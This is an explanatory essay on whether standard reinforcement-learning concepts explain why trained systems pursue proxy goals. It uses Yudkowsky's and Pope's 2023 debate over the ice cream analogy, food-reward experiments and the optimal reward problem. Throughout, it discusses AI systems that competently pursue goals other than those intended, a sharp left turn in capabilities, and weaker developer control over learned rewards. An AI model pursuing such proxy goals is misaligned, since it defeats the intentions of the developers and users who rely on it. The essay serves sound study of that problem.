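# Do reinforcement-learning concepts suffice to explain why learned systems pursue proxy goals?

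## What do the two sides disagree about?

In machine learning, a proxy goal is something that correlated with the designer's intended goal during training but can stop doing so later. Systems that learn by trial and reward sometimes competently pursue such a proxy. Human appetite is the usual comparison. A taste for sugar, salt and fat once went along with good nutrition, but now it leads people to ice cream. In early 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing pessimist about advanced AI, and Quintin Pope, a much more hopeful researcher, drew opposite lessons from this comparison. Yudkowsky suggested that such failures might call for a different way of building AI. Pope replied that standard reinforcement-learning concepts explain them. Whether Pope's reply succeeds depends on what the explanation is for.

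### The standard language

A music app might choose the next song using a policy, which is a rule for choosing in each situation. The situation might be the hour, the day and the last few songs played. In this example, the policy is a neural network, a very large formula with millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in the situation and outputs a probability for each song. The makers' intended goal is for listeners to enjoy the music, but the app can't measure enjoyment directly. So they write a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to what the system does during training. Theirs gives 1 when the listener hears a song to the end and 0 when she skips it. Reinforcement learning (RL) is training that makes actions followed by higher reward more likely in similar situations.

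Rewards often arrive late. If the makers had scored the app by how long it stayed open each evening, and the listener closed it after eleven songs, the cause might have been the eleventh song, a jarring change at the eighth, or supper. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which earlier choices deserve credit or blame for a later result. Simple methods spread the credit over all the earlier choices and rely on many evenings of data to average out unrelated causes such as supper.

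Nobody sets the parameters by hand. Gradient descent adjusts them in many small steps, each in the direction that most improves a numerical score. It belongs to a broad family of methods, loosely called hill-climbing, that keep making small changes for the better, and Yudkowsky counts natural selection in the same family. In RL the most basic way to apply it is the policy-gradient rule:

θ ← θ + α × (R − b) × ∇ log π(a | s; θ)

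Here θ (theta) stands for all the parameters together, and the arrow means "replace the left side with the right". The letter s is the situation, a is the action the system took in it, and π(a | s; θ) is the probability that the policy gave to that action. The gradient, ∇, gives the direction in which a small change to the parameters most quickly raises the quantity written after it, in this case the logarithm of that probability. R is the reward that followed, and the baseline b is the average reward to expect in that situation, so R − b measures how much better than expected the action turned out. The small positive number α (alpha) sets the length of the step. The update raises the log-probability of an action in proportion to how much better than expected it turned out, and lowers it if it turned out worse.

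Suppose the app chooses between a quiet song and a loud one, and a single parameter sets their probabilities through the usual S-shaped curve. Each starts at 50 per cent, the baseline b is the expected reward, 0.5, and α is 0.4. If the app plays the quiet song and the listener hears it out, R − b is 0.5 and the probability of the quiet song rises to about 52.5 per cent. If she skips it, the probability falls to about 47.5 per cent. Averaged over many plays, these steps follow the slope of expected reward, because each step is weighted by how often its action occurs and π × ∇ log π equals ∇π. The baseline makes the steps less erratic but does not change their average, because probabilities always sum to 1 and their slopes therefore sum to 0.

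The rule does not contain the intended goal. It uses R as a multiplier on whatever the system did in the situations it met. Suppose all the training took place in the evening, when this listener enjoys quiet songs. A policy of playing what she enjoys and a policy of playing quiet songs earn the same reward every night, so the rewards don't favour either one. Then she takes the phone on a morning run. The difference between the situations in training and those the system meets later is a distribution shift, and here it means that the two policies would choose different songs. If the makers have frozen the parameters, the app keeps playing quiet songs. If it is still learning, her skips make it play them less often, and it acquires a new habit. Both cases look like "training in one place, behaviour in another", and much of the 2023 argument arose because people were picturing different cases.

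### The exchange of February and March 2023

Yudkowsky, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and founded the LessWrong community blog, appeared on the cryptocurrency podcast Bankless in February 2023. One of the hosts asked why it should be so difficult to give an AI even basic morality. According to Bankless' *Full Transcript*, he replied that he doubted anyone could get a powerful AI to do even the simpler task of copying a strawberry, cell for cell, without destroying the world as a side effect. As evidence, he cited natural selection, which optimized humans for one quantity, inclusive genetic fitness. This is how well an organism's genes spread, counting copies carried by relatives. Yet humans had no concept of genes until scientists developed one. Their drives tended to produce offspring in the environment that shaped them, but in new environments the same drives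 lead people to have sex with condoms.

He argued that no law of physics, computation or mathematics guarantees that hill-climbing on a simple criterion yields an intelligence that wants that criterion. One counterexample is enough to establish this, and humans are one. He also made the stronger claim that a mismatch is the obvious thing to expect with AI. That is a forecast, and it needs more support than a single case can give.

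A little later, the hosts asked what goals an AI might have, and Yudkowsky used ice cream as an analogy. People evolved to want strawberries, honey and fatty cooked meat, but ice cream fits their taste buds better than anything in the environment that shaped them. He suggested, as a "very unreliable wild guess", that a system trained very hard to predict humans might similarly come to like small human-like things that are easier to predict than humans.

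Yudkowsky made the remark about methodology while imagining a history in which researchers have fifty years and can start over without penalty after destroying the world. The first hopeful teams fail. Their successors notice that optimizing for one thing on the outside has produced another on the inside, and start to ask whether gradient descent, or any huge array of numbers that nobody understands, can do the job: "You know, maybe we need different methodology." Yudkowsky plainly shares their doubt, but he did not say what the other methodology would be.

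In March Quintin Pope responded to the interview claim by claim in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), where he put his own estimate of AI doom at around 5 per cent. He explained the ice cream example by saying that evolution gave people reward circuitry that fires for sugar, fat and salt, so eating ice cream triggers it and makes them more inclined to eat ice cream again. This is roughly how the policy-gradient rule works. The lesson for AI, as far as he could tell, was "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions". He did not claim this was easy, since modern RL often uses learned reward functions whose exact contours their makers do not know. But he read Yudkowsky as holding that the field needs an entirely new paradigm "to even begin to address" such failures, and he thought the standard terms of RL were enough to begin.

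A commenter under the post asked whether the proposal was just to avoid misaligned AI by using the true reward function. The commenter argued that nobody had claimed RL's failures were unexpected under RL theory: "Of course you can explain it using the standard language of RL!" But unless people can predict those failures from the inside, the commenter said, the agents they build will still fail in those ways. The commenter also asked where, if the current paradigm can avoid the problem, there is a system that starts eating the ice cream, recognises that this should not earn reward, and overrides its own reward machinery, and how anyone trained it.

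Pope answered that he was not proposing anything. His claim was that ice cream does not illustrate a failure that matters for alignment, the project of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. On his account a person who eats ice cream, gets reward and eats more ice cream has not misgeneralized at all, and anyone who looked at which actions led to reward could have predicted the result. He sorted the possible origins of a bad behaviour in two. Either training rewarded that very behaviour, or something else happened, such as a spurious correlation in the training data, or rewarded fragments of behaviour combining into something new. Ice cream, he said, belongs with the directly rewarded cases. The commenter put it with the others, because from evolution's side the ancestral diet could not distinguish "seek nourishing food" from "seek whatever sets off these taste buds". (Who stands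 in for the designer in this story, and whether evolution resembles training in the first place, is a separate quarrel.)

Yudkowsky commented briefly in the thread that he was surprised anyone would choose to rebut an unscripted podcast for a lay audience, and pointed to his written list of arguments, *AGI Ruin*. Item 16 of that list makes the point more carefully. It says that even hard training on an exact score does not create, inside the AI, a representation of that score which the AI goes on pursuing after a distribution shift. This is harder to answer than the ice cream story, because it applies even when the score is right on every training example, as the music app's was every evening. "Don't reward bad actions" is advice for a reward function that scores the wrong things.

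### What would it take to suffice?

The commenter's complaint distinguishes three senses of Pope's word "explain". A set of concepts may suffice to *describe* a failure, which means accounting for it afterwards. For example, the listener's lullabies make sense once someone notices that quiet songs earned reward on every training evening. The concepts may suffice to *predict* the failure from what is known before the run. This is harder, because the same evenings would have fitted many other preferences, such as one for slow songs or for whichever singer happened to record most of the quiet songs. Or the concepts may suffice to *prevent* the failure, by showing the makers how to train an app that never fails this way.

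The app's makers can prevent a proxy goal without predicting it. If they add mornings, gyms and car journeys to the training data, they rule out many proxies without finding out which one the app would have learned. They can also predict a proxy without being able to prevent it, if they know their reward function has a flaw but cannot write a better one, a difficulty Pope concedes for learned reward functions.

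Both sides now agree that reinforcement-learning concepts can describe these failures, and the commenter granted this emphatically. This is some evidence against the view Pope was attacking, since a field with useful terms for its failures has at least begun to address them. But it does little to answer item 16, or anyone who asked for a way to predict or prevent the failures.

The two sides disagree about prediction, but less than it appears. Asked on Bankless what an AI would end up wanting, Yudkowsky answered "darned if I know", and he doubted that anyone who had never seen a human could have worked out the shape of one from natural selection. He was confident that an AI's goals would diverge from what it was trained for, but not about how. Pope claims that behaviours are predictable when training rewarded them directly. In other cases, his method of looking at what earned reward gives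 no unique answer, and those are the cases that worry both of them.

### Which methodology, and different how?

"Different methodology" is no clearer than "suffice", and the three participants each interpreted it differently. Pope took it to mean new concepts, a paradigm the field would have to adopt before it could "get a handle on such issues". The commenter took it to mean a training method that works better than RL for finding agents, and allowed that the change might be small. One example was adding experience replay, a standard technique in which a system learns again from stored past episodes. A larger change would be moving from agents that follow a learned policy to agents that make plans. On Bankless, Yudkowsky expressed doubts about gradient descent and inscrutable matrices, which suggests he meant building minds in some other way altogether. Replacing gradient descent with simulated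 evolution would not satisfy him, since natural selection is his main example of the failure, even though he thought it finds simpler solutions than gradient descent does.

Yudkowsky and Pope disagree about how much control developers have over the goals a trained system ends up with. Neither thinks the field needs new concepts to describe these failures, and both reject the idea that a system simply adopts its training score as its goal. Yudkowsky sees this mismatch between score and goal as the central problem. Pope, if anything, goes further, writing that optimizing a network on an objective "almost never" produces goals directed at maximizing that objective. He finds this reassuring because he thinks rewards and data still shape what a system values, and developers choose both.

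The two sides are closest on changes to training. Pope's advice about bad actions is itself such a change, and hardly anyone would call the commenter's smaller examples a new paradigm. They still disagree about whether better rewards and data, within current RL, would prevent the failure in systems far more capable than those of 2023. They are furthest apart on giving up gradient descent. Pope lists eleven departures from ordinary practice that people have tried, including networks that edit their own weights and architectures found by simulated evolution, and reports that most do not work very well. When such advances do work, he finds that they typically fit in with existing alignment techniques. The list is fair evidence that the current approach is hard to beat on performance. It is weaker evidence about whether another approach would be easier to direct toward intended goals, because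 the people who tried these things mostly wanted better performance, and several of the eleven still use gradient descent.

Later in the thread, another commenter questioned how much control developers have. They choose a reward mechanism rather than each reward, and once an agent leaves its curated training data and keeps learning in the world, they are in the same position as evolution. Someone replied that standard engineering practice is to prevent the system from learning in the world, log whatever surprises it, build those surprises into a simulator, and retrain in batches. This works well for the music app. After a disappointing first morning run, an engineer reads the log and describes what went wrong in ordinary RL terms, and the next version plays something faster. Describing the failure is most of what is needed to prevent another, because the first one does almost no harm. Yudkowsky's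 imagined fifty years of retries without lasting harm grant the same condition, and he expected the field to solve the problem under it. He objected that with a sufficiently powerful system, there would be no chance to try again after the first failure.

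## How does a person come to like ice cream?

Pope's reply to Yudkowsky, *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, relies on a causal account of appetite, parts of which food researchers have tested. In Pope's account, ancestors who happened to eat foods high in sugar, fat and salt tended to have more children, so selection favoured brain circuits that made their owners seek out such foods. How strongly these inherited circuits fire depends on how full a person is and on her mood. Once ice cream has activated them and a child has come to want more, she learns to steer her walks past a shop that sells it. Sellers earn more from foods that people crave, so they develop foods that activate the circuits more strongly.

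In RL terms, the circuits are the reward function, the child's brain is the learner, and her detour past the shop is part of her policy. Pope draws the testable conclusion that the child would not come to seek ice cream if eating it brought no reward.

### Taste, and what happens after swallowing

Yudkowsky spoke of ice cream fitting the taste buds, and taste is part of why people come to like it. The tongue has a receptor called CD36, which binds fatty acids. The review *Brain Imaging of Taste Perception in Obesity* cites experiments that removed the gene for CD36 in animals and found that a preference for fatty tastes depends on it.

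But some of the reward arrives later, unnoticed, from the gut. *Habitual daily intake of a sweet and fatty snack modulates reward processing* (Edwin Thanarajah, DiFeliceantonio and colleagues, 2023) summarises how this works. When cells in the intestine sense fat, the vagus nerve carries a signal to the brain and changes the activity of dopamine, a chemical messenger that is central to learning from reward. The signal for sugar arises when the body's cells burn glucose for fuel. The brain uses these signals to learn which flavours, sights and places go with energy. In a 2013 experiment cited in the paper, de Araujo and colleagues measured people's brain responses to a calorie-free drink. The responses correlated with how much the same drink had raised their blood glucose when it contained calories. *Fat and Carbohydrate Interact to Potentiate Food Reward in Healthy Weight* (Perszyk, Hutelin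 and colleagues, 2021) reports that the responses did not correlate with how much people said they liked the drink.

Ice cream delivers the energy that the gut checks for, unlike an artificial sweetener, which roughly speaking sets off a detector for nourishment without supplying any. But energy is no longer scarce, as it was in ancestral times, for most of the people who buy ice cream, so extra energy no longer leads to more children.

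Experiments on mice come closest to Pope's test of removing the reward. Edwin Thanarajah and colleagues describe work in which mice were kept on a high-fat diet. When the experimenters put fat directly into their stomachs, the mice released less dopamine than usual and lost some of their preference for low-fat foods. The diet had depleted a messenger molecule that the gut uses to signal fat, and supplying that molecule restored both the dopamine and the preference. So the preference follows changes in the reward signal, as Pope's account requires. But the experiment doesn't show whether the mice would have acquired the preference without the signal, because they already had it.

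### Fat and carbohydrate together

Ice cream combines fat with sugar, and the combination seems to matter more than the amounts. DiFeliceantonio and colleagues (2018) had people in Germany bid against a computer for snacks that got their energy mostly from fat, mostly from carbohydrate, or from both. People bid more for the mixed snacks, even though they liked all three kinds equally and the calories were the same. Perszyk and colleagues later calculated the effect size by dividing the average difference in bids by its spread across people. It was 1.10 for mixed snacks compared with carbohydrate snacks, which is large, and 0.54 compared with fat snacks, which is moderate. Activity in the striatum, a brain region that handles reward, also followed the bids more closely for the mixed snacks.

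Perszyk and colleagues repeated the auction in Connecticut, and the result held only in part. Their participants were 30 people of healthy weight and 30 who were overweight or obese. They arrived hungry and bid up to five dollars on each of 36 pictured 120-calorie snacks. One randomly chosen bid counted. If it beat the computer's, the person bought the snack, and otherwise they kept the five dollars. The healthy-weight group bid more for mixed snacks than for carbohydrate snacks, but the difference between mixed and fatty snacks was small enough to be chance. The heavier group showed no reliable effect. Perszyk and colleagues had expected this might happen, because obesity often goes with weaker responses to signals from the gut. People also bid less for snacks with more calories per gram, apparently because those snacks are cheap in shops. A bid therefore measures what someone has learned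 about prices as well as how rewarding the food is.

Rats show a similar pattern, and price can't influence what they eat. In *Snack food intake in ad libitum fed rats*, rats ate as much of a mixture of fat and carbohydrate as they did of potato chips, but less of either nutrient alone. Hoch, Kreitz and colleagues (2015) found in *Fat/carbohydrate ratio but not energy density determines snack food intake* that rats that were already full ate most at a particular ratio of fat to carbohydrate. The mixture changed activity in fewer parts of the brain than chips did, and by a smaller amount, so chips must have some appeal that the two nutrients don't account for.

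Fat and carbohydrate signal through separate pathways, and Perszyk and colleagues suggest that the signals strengthen each other when they arrive together. This fits Pope's chain but complicates it, because "circuits that fire for sugar and fat" implies that the two effects simply add, while the evidence suggests that they interact. Nobody has shown whether selection favoured the interaction or whether it is a by-product of having two pathways. Dana Small, the senior researcher on the 2018 study, told Hathaway (2018) that breast milk is the only natural food high in both fat and carbohydrate. If she is right, adult foragers rarely encountered a single food that would have triggered the interaction.

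### Eight weeks of yoghurt

The middle step in the chain is that eating a rewarding food makes a person more inclined to eat it again. A randomised trial by Edwin Thanarajah and colleagues bears on this step. For eight weeks, people of normal weight added two small yoghurts a day to their usual diet. 26 of them ate yoghurts high in fat and sugar, and the other 23 ate yoghurts with the same calories but little fat or sugar. Before and after the eight weeks, everyone rated puddings that ranged from fat-free to about 16 per cent fat, and had their brains scanned while they sipped milkshake.

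Afterwards, the rich-yoghurt group wanted the fat-free pudding less, compared with the other group. Their midbrains, where many dopamine cells sit, responded more strongly to a signal that milkshake was coming. The two groups did not differ in weight gain, so the food itself seems to have caused the change. But Pope's chain predicts that people would go looking for more rich yoghurt, and the trial did not measure this. The rich-yoghurt group also wanted the fattiest pudding less, which is hard to explain if they had simply learned to love fat. Both groups lost some of their desire for the less sweet versions of an apple juice, and the two diets did not differ in their effect on how much people wanted sugar.

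In the scanner, people also learned to predict whether a high or low tone would lead to a picture of a face or a house, while the experimenters kept changing the odds. The task involved no food or prizes, yet several brain regions now tracked prediction errors more strongly in the rich-yoghurt group. A prediction error is the gap between what someone expected and what happened, like the R − b in the policy-gradient rule, except that here it concerned pictures rather than reward. Edwin Thanarajah and colleagues take this as a sign that the diet changed learning in general. The music app's way of learning doesn't change like this, because its step size α stays at 0.4 whatever songs it plays.

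Later findings are mixed. In *A short-term, high-caloric diet has prolonged effects on brain insulin action* (2025), healthy men who briefly overate sweet and fatty snacks became less sensitive to reward and more sensitive to punishment when learning, then returned to normal within a week of resuming their usual diet. Their food cravings did not change. A 2024 review, *Comparing body composition between the sweet-liking phenotypes*, accepts that people learn what to eat from what happened when they ate it before, but calls the evidence for addiction-like effects of sweet tastes largely inconclusive. There is thus good evidence that animals learn to want more of a food by eating it, but much weaker evidence that each helping of dessert makes the next one harder to resist.

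A person inherits the receptors on the tongue, the pathways from the gut, and the machinery that links a flavour to what follows it. She learns the value of particular foods, what they look like and where to get them. Perszyk and colleagues accepted only people who had spent most of the past five years in the United States, because they expected the effect to depend on previous experience of American snacks. Pope calls the circuitry hard-coded, which is true of the wiring, but its responses seem to change with diet. In the mice, a fatty diet weakened the reward signal itself. In RL terms, the reward function changes in response to the policy. This is hard to analyse, but standard concepts can still describe it.

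### Honey and animal fat

Yudkowsky introduced the example with the claim that nothing in the ancestral environment had as much sugar, salt and fat together as ice cream. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that this is clearly false, because Yudkowsky himself had mentioned honey and gazelles, and anyone who had both could pour the honey over the gazelle. The commenter gave figures for honey (82 per cent sugar), animal fat (100 per cent fat, 0.15 per cent salt) and ice cream. The mixtures work out as follows.

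| Food | Sugar | Fat | Salt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical ice cream | about 20% | about 10% | 0.08% |
| Ice cream made to be liked as much as possible | about 15% | about 15% | not given |
| Half honey, half animal fat | 41% | 50% | 0.075% |
| 30% honey, 70% animal fat | 25% | 70% | 0.105% |

The arithmetic is right. The equal mixture has twice the sugar of typical ice cream and five times the fat, but slightly too little salt, which is why the commenter also offered the fattier mixture. Fresh animal fat contains some water, so the figure of 100 per cent fat is slightly too high, but at 80 per cent the equal mixture would still be 40 per cent fat. The calculation shows that foragers could have made such a food, but this doesn't show that they often did. It is also compatible with Small's remark, which was about single foods.

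In a comment that appears on his forum profile, Yudkowsky replied, "Somehow I never thought about it that way. Point conceded." He thought the analogy survived but was now harder to explain. People ended up preferring a food that did not exist in the ancestral environment and lacks the vitamins and minerals that ancestral food reliably supplied. Its appeal also depends on things like being cold instead of melted, which match nothing obvious in the ancestral past. He added that hardly anyone could have foreseen this, though that is a separate question. As a simpler example, he suggested men scrolling through pornography on Tumblr. Two-dimensional images did not exist in the ancestral environment, and an endless supply of new ones exploits the Coolidge effect, the tendency of males to regain sexual interest when a new partner appears. Biologists call such a thing a superstimulus, an artificial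 object that sets off an inherited response more strongly than the natural object does.

The concession also weakens Pope's position. If the circuits simply fired for sugar, fat and salt, people should prefer honey-drenched fat to ice cream. Research on food partly explains why they don't. The rats had a favourite ratio, and the best-liked ice cream in the table is less sugary than the typical kind. The evidence on fat is less clear. *The battle over “food addiction”* (2025) reports that people of normal weight preferred more fat with no upper limit, and that adding sugar made them like fatty foods more. Melted ice cream tastes far too sweet, so the commenter guessed that people may have an inborn aversion to very sweet food, and that chilling dulls the taste enough to get past it while the sugar still reaches the blood. This is speculation, but it would fit an RL explanation in which sugar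 is rewarded, excessive sweetness is penalised, and ice cream earns the reward while avoiding the penalty.

### A reward that stands in for fitness

Pope's 2023 argument depends on selection having produced a reward that differs from fitness. RL already had a theory of why that should happen, known as the optimal reward problem, which Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto set out in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009).

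They distinguish two functions. A fitness function scores a whole life by whatever standard matters in the end. For an animal this might be the number of surviving offspring, and for an engineered system it would be how well the system did what its designer intended. A reward function has to produce its numbers while the life is going on, from things the learner can sense at the time. The best reward function is then

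r* = argmax over r in R of E[ F(h) ], where h is the life of learner A, trained on r, in an environment drawn from P

A learner A learns from a reward function r in some environment and lives out a history h, which has fitness F(h). The optimal reward function r* is the one in the available set R that gives the highest average fitness over many environments drawn from P, the range that such learners face. The definition does not require r* to resemble F.

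Singh, Lewis and Barto tried this in small simulated worlds, searching through many possible reward functions and recording the fitness each produced. In one world, an agent moved around a grid with two boxes. To eat, it had to open a closed box and take the food immediately, before the food escaped. Fitness was the number of meals eaten. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first half of every life. The best reward functions rewarded the agent for opening boxes as well as for eating, so it practised on empty boxes and was ready when the food arrived. In another world, the agent could eat only when it was not thirsty. Fitness depended only on the time spent free of hunger, but the best reward functions also penalised thirst.

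A learner with unlimited experience and perfect planning could learn from fitness alone without any disadvantage. But a real learner has only one life, and feedback about its fitness arrives late and is mixed with luck. Suppose a forager can eat from either of two bushes, and a lifetime at the better bush raises the expected number of surviving children from 2.0 to 2.1. If luck alone makes that number vary by about 1.5 from one forager to the next, it would take roughly 1,800 lives at each bush to distinguish the difference from noise (at two standard errors). A population can accumulate that much experience over many generations, and selection can store the result as a liking for the taste of food from the better bush. Each forager then gets useful feedback within seconds of a bite, which is why a well-chosen proxy is a good way around the credit-assignment problem.

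Ackley and Littman had already shown, in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (1991), that such a reward can arise with no one searching for it. They simulated a world of plants, trees and predators. Each creature inherited two small neural networks. One assigned a value to the current situation and stayed fixed for life. The other chose actions, and learned during the creature's life to bring about situations with higher values. Creatures that gathered enough energy reproduced, with mutations, and those that ran out died, so nobody had to score them for fitness. Populations that could both evolve and learn did better than populations that could do only one.

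They also ran one successful population far beyond the original time limit, until it died out, and noticed an effect they called shielding. Once creatures inherited good enough behaviour, they did well from birth, and a bad judging network did them little harm, so selection stopped correcting it. An evolved reward can therefore drift away from fitness even in a world that hasn't changed, wherever the creature's other habits protect it from the effects.

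This work helps Pope's case more than the ice cream chain does. It shows that standard RL can describe a gap between a designer's objective and an agent's reward, and can specify when the gap is useful. It also helps Yudkowsky's case, because the gap in these simulations is not a mistake. A designer who solved the optimal reward problem perfectly would still get an agent that pursues something other than fitness. The advice "don't reward bad actions" would not have warned the designer, since the rewarded actions were good throughout P. The reward's effects outside P don't enter the average, so they can't influence the search. If the box-opening agent were moved to a warehouse of boxes that will never hold food, it would still be rewarded for opening them.

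## Which part of the human story resembles training an AI?

The box-opening agents came from two nested searches. An outer search chose the reward function, and an inner learner then picked up habits that earned the reward. Two similar processes shape people. Natural selection shaped the circuits that make sugar pleasant, and each child then learns what to eat. Anyone drawing a lesson about AI from people's taste for ice cream has to decide which of these processes corresponds to training a network. Yudkowsky's lesson assumes it is natural selection, and Pope's assumes it is learning within the child's lifetime.

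### One run and a test, or two runs?

If evolution is the training and modern life is the deployment, the result is alarming, because selection trained people to pursue gazelle meat and honey, and they went on to pursue ice cream. Nothing about their behaviour in training would have predicted their behaviour afterwards.

Now suppose that training an AI resembles the learning a person does in one lifetime. Children come to like the foods that gave them reward, which fully explains why a forager's child likes gazelle and a modern child likes ice cream. Pope wrote in his objections to the Bankless interview that the only lesson here for a single training process is that a learner tends to repeat what earned it reward, which is what people already thought rewards did.

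He defended the lifetime mapping by dividing every learning system into three levels.

| Level | What it does | In a person | In an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Sets up the learning process | Genome | Training code |
| Middle | Stores what the system has learned | Connectome, the pattern of connections between brain cells | Weights, the adjustable parameters |
| Bottom | Applies it to the present situation | Activity of brain cells | Activity of artificial neurons |

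The purpose of training an AI is to put useful information into the middle level, while natural selection works almost entirely on the top one. A mother who knows where the good berries grow can't pass this on through her genes, so her daughter has to learn it too. Pope allows that the genome wires some reflexes directly, such as pulling a hand back from a hot stove, and that it influences people's values through their reward circuits. But on his account, most of what a person knows and wants gets into the connectome after birth.

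In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Pope concludes that ancestral and modern people are two separate training runs. If the makers of the music app train it on evenings, freeze it and test it on a morning jog, they have done one training run. If they instead wipe the phone and train a fresh copy of the same code on morning jogs, they have done two. The fresh copy will play fast songs, but that doesn't mean the evening copy generalized badly.

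Pope adds that two systems trained on different data usually differ more from each other than one system's behavior differs across both kinds of data. People who treat human history as one training run followed by a test will therefore expect too much instability from AI. This is plausible, but he offers no measurement of it. His claim that human history resembles two training runs is better supported. A woman who grew up without ice cream and first tried it at forty would be a closer human parallel to a test, but even she would start learning from the first spoonful, which a frozen network would not.

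### A billion steps for every one

Pope's essay argues against a forecast known as the sharp left turn, in which an AI's abilities suddenly begin to generalize across many domains while the methods that kept it aligned stop working. People who make this forecast often cite human history, in which biological evolution proceeded slowly for a long time and human technology then advanced rapidly.

Pope explains the take-off mostly by comparing how fast brains and evolution learn. If a brain makes two updates a second and a generation lasts twenty years, each person makes about 1.2 billion learning updates for every one that evolution makes. In most species, nearly all of that learning is lost at death. Once culture lets people pass on even one ten-thousandth of what they learn, knowledge accumulates about 100,000 times faster than through evolution. No sensible AI developer would run a billion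 steps of learning, delete the learner, make one small change to the training code and start again. Researchers have tried milder forms of nested training. One method that Pope cites used 10 to 40 times more computing on the inner loop than on the outer, and later work matched its performance after removing almost all of the inner loop.

Pope thinks the nested structure also explains why people don't want genetic fitness. Selection could adjust their reward circuits but not their values. Ancestral humans had no concept of fitness, so selection couldn't favour circuits that would make people value it. It would have been an enormous coincidence if those circuits had made people value fitness anyway once they discovered it. In an earlier post, he compared this to steering a plane to a particular airport only by changing the shape of the fuselage at take-off, without knowing where the airport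 is. Gradient descent, by contrast, adjusts the weights throughout training, and a language model can learn the concept of human values during that time. That removes one obstacle to getting a model to share those values, although a model can have a concept without caring about it.

Pope thinks evolution can teach us little about AI. He imagines a car company whose cars sometimes explode. Investigators find that the owners, who are insane space clowns, fitted landmines as hubcaps. Other car makers have to worry about fire, but studying these explosions won't help them design a fuel tank. Similarly, if we understand the mechanism behind a human outcome, and AI development lacks that mechanism, we should stop citing the outcome altogether.

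The essay won first prize in a contest run by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. In a long reply, *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that Pope was arguing that human history supports neither side. Pope commented under the reply that Mowshowitz had almost completely missed the structure of his argument. The essay lists what a developer would have to do to cause a sharp left turn for the same reasons that humans had one: build an inner learner whose objective leaves out human values, give it about a billion times more optimization than the outer process, and never intervene while it learns. So Pope does not object to biological comparisons if the causes match.

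The rule is sound, but Pope applies it too quickly to human wants. His billion-to-one ratio explains why culture changed faster than genes, but not why people want sweetness instead of fitness. To produce that preference, selection only had to set a reward and leave each learner to learn from it. The resulting gap between the learner's goals and fitness can appear even when the inner learner is quite modest, as it was in the simulated grid with the boxes. AI training doesn't have Pope's ratio, but developers may still set a reward and leave the system to learn from it.

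### Are developers in evolution's position?

The commenters who discussed systems that learn after deployment suggested that developers could keep control by freezing the system and retraining it in supervised batches. This works as long as somebody recognises the system's failures.

Even during training, though, developers choose the mechanism that assigns rewards, not each reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers from a language model, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they prefer. The reward model then scores the language model's later answers, and no human sees most of those scores. The reward model plays roughly the same role as the inherited circuits that make sugar and fat rewarding, and developers, like evolution, influence the scores without assigning them directly.

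Developers can still correct rewards in ways that evolution can't. When the reward model scores a bad answer highly, they can collect more comparisons and correct it, or add training data aimed at the fault. Natural selection never corrects a misplaced reward during an individual's life. Estimates of how much faster developers can correct their mistakes are guesses. One participant in a later discussion assumed that differences in fitness take about fifty years to show, roughly the time needed to count grandchildren, and that an AI design cycle takes about five months. That makes developers about a hundred times faster, but the participant doubted that this was a big difference, because an AI may do more thinking in those months than a human does in a lifetime. Someone else replied that familiar failures such as contraception took 10,000 to 300,000 years to appear, and that selection on mammals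 typically needs thousands of years to produce a noticeable trait, which would make the developers' advantage far larger.

A third mapping compares the long training of a language model to evolution, and what happens in its context window, the stretch of text it can take into account at once, to a lifetime. Yudkowsky seems to have something like this mapping in mind. He had said on Bankless that current AI doesn't get smarter as it runs, and he later explained under Pope's post that he meant GPT-4, OpenAI's model at the time, doesn't get smarter each time someone runs it. Pope was surprised, because he had never thought of comparing a whole human life to one run of a finished model.

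If the context window corresponds to a human lifetime, several of Pope's complaints about evolution also apply to gradient descent. It too makes tiny changes over an enormous number of steps, and many parts of the process are much less intelligent than the engineers running it. Developers usually train a model first to predict the next piece of text because that is easy to score, but they want it to give useful answers.

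The three levels count against this mapping. Selection doesn't preserve what each animal learned, while gradient descent stores what it extracts from each text in the weights. Even if a model writes 50,000 words of reasoning before it receives a single score, the policy-gradient rule adjusts the probability of everything it wrote, whereas selection can't act directly on an animal's thoughts. The resemblance grows after deployment, because gradient descent then doesn't act on what a model works out in its context unless the developers collect it and train on it. The mapping therefore fits best when a system does a lot of new learning between updates.

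### What a mathematical likeness can settle

Some people who defend the evolution analogy point to a mathematical relation between selection and gradient descent. A simple version treats the genome as a list of numbers, θ. Each offspring has the genome θ + δ, where δ is a small random mutation that averages zero and has variance σ² in every direction, and it leaves descendants in proportion to its fitness, F. For small mutations, F(θ + δ) is approximately F(θ) × (1 + δ · ∇ log F(θ)). Weighting each mutation by the number of its descendants gives the average change after selection:

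E[ δ (1 + δ · ∇ log F(θ)) ] = σ² ∇ log F(θ)

The population moves, on average, a short way up the slope of log-fitness, much as the music app moves up the slope of expected reward. Critics object that real populations split into species, and that the noise in evolution has a different shape from the noise in gradient descent. These objections make "equivalent" too strong a word, but the two processes share more than chance and local improvement.

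The calculation doesn't answer Pope's objection, because θ means something different in each case. In selection, θ is the genome, and F summarises everything that happens when a brain built from that genome lives and learns. In training, θ is the weights, which hold what the system has learned. Both processes are hill-climbing, as Yudkowsky says, but they adjust different levels of Pope's table.

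### Is fitness a goal at all?

One commenter thought Pope had answered the wrong complaint. A child who learns to enjoy licking cold things and then puts her tongue on a frozen metal pole has misgeneralized from her own rewards. Ice cream does trigger her reward circuits, so wanting it instead illustrates the gap between what selection favoured and what people want, which remains however one describes childhood.

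In reply to a similar point, Pope said that we aren't evolution, so what it "intended" doesn't matter, and that we can choose an AI's training data and decide what to reward. Another commenter granted that an agent doing what it was rewarded for isn't a failure of generalization, but called it a failure to choose the right reward. He or she expected developers to make the same mistake because simple scoring rules are easier to write than correct ones. By this point the two sides agree about the child but disagree about whether a careful developer has to repeat what evolution did.

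A more radical objection is that selection had no goal for people to depart from. *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between an invented optimist, Simplicia, and an invented pessimist, Doomimir, illustrates it with cattle breeding. We say that a farmer who breeds from the best milkers is breeding for milk, not for fitness, even though fitness can be defined as whatever selection favours. If we describe nature the same way, Simplicia suggests, then selection favoured mating, hunting, gathering, making allies and avoiding disease, most of which people still want to do.

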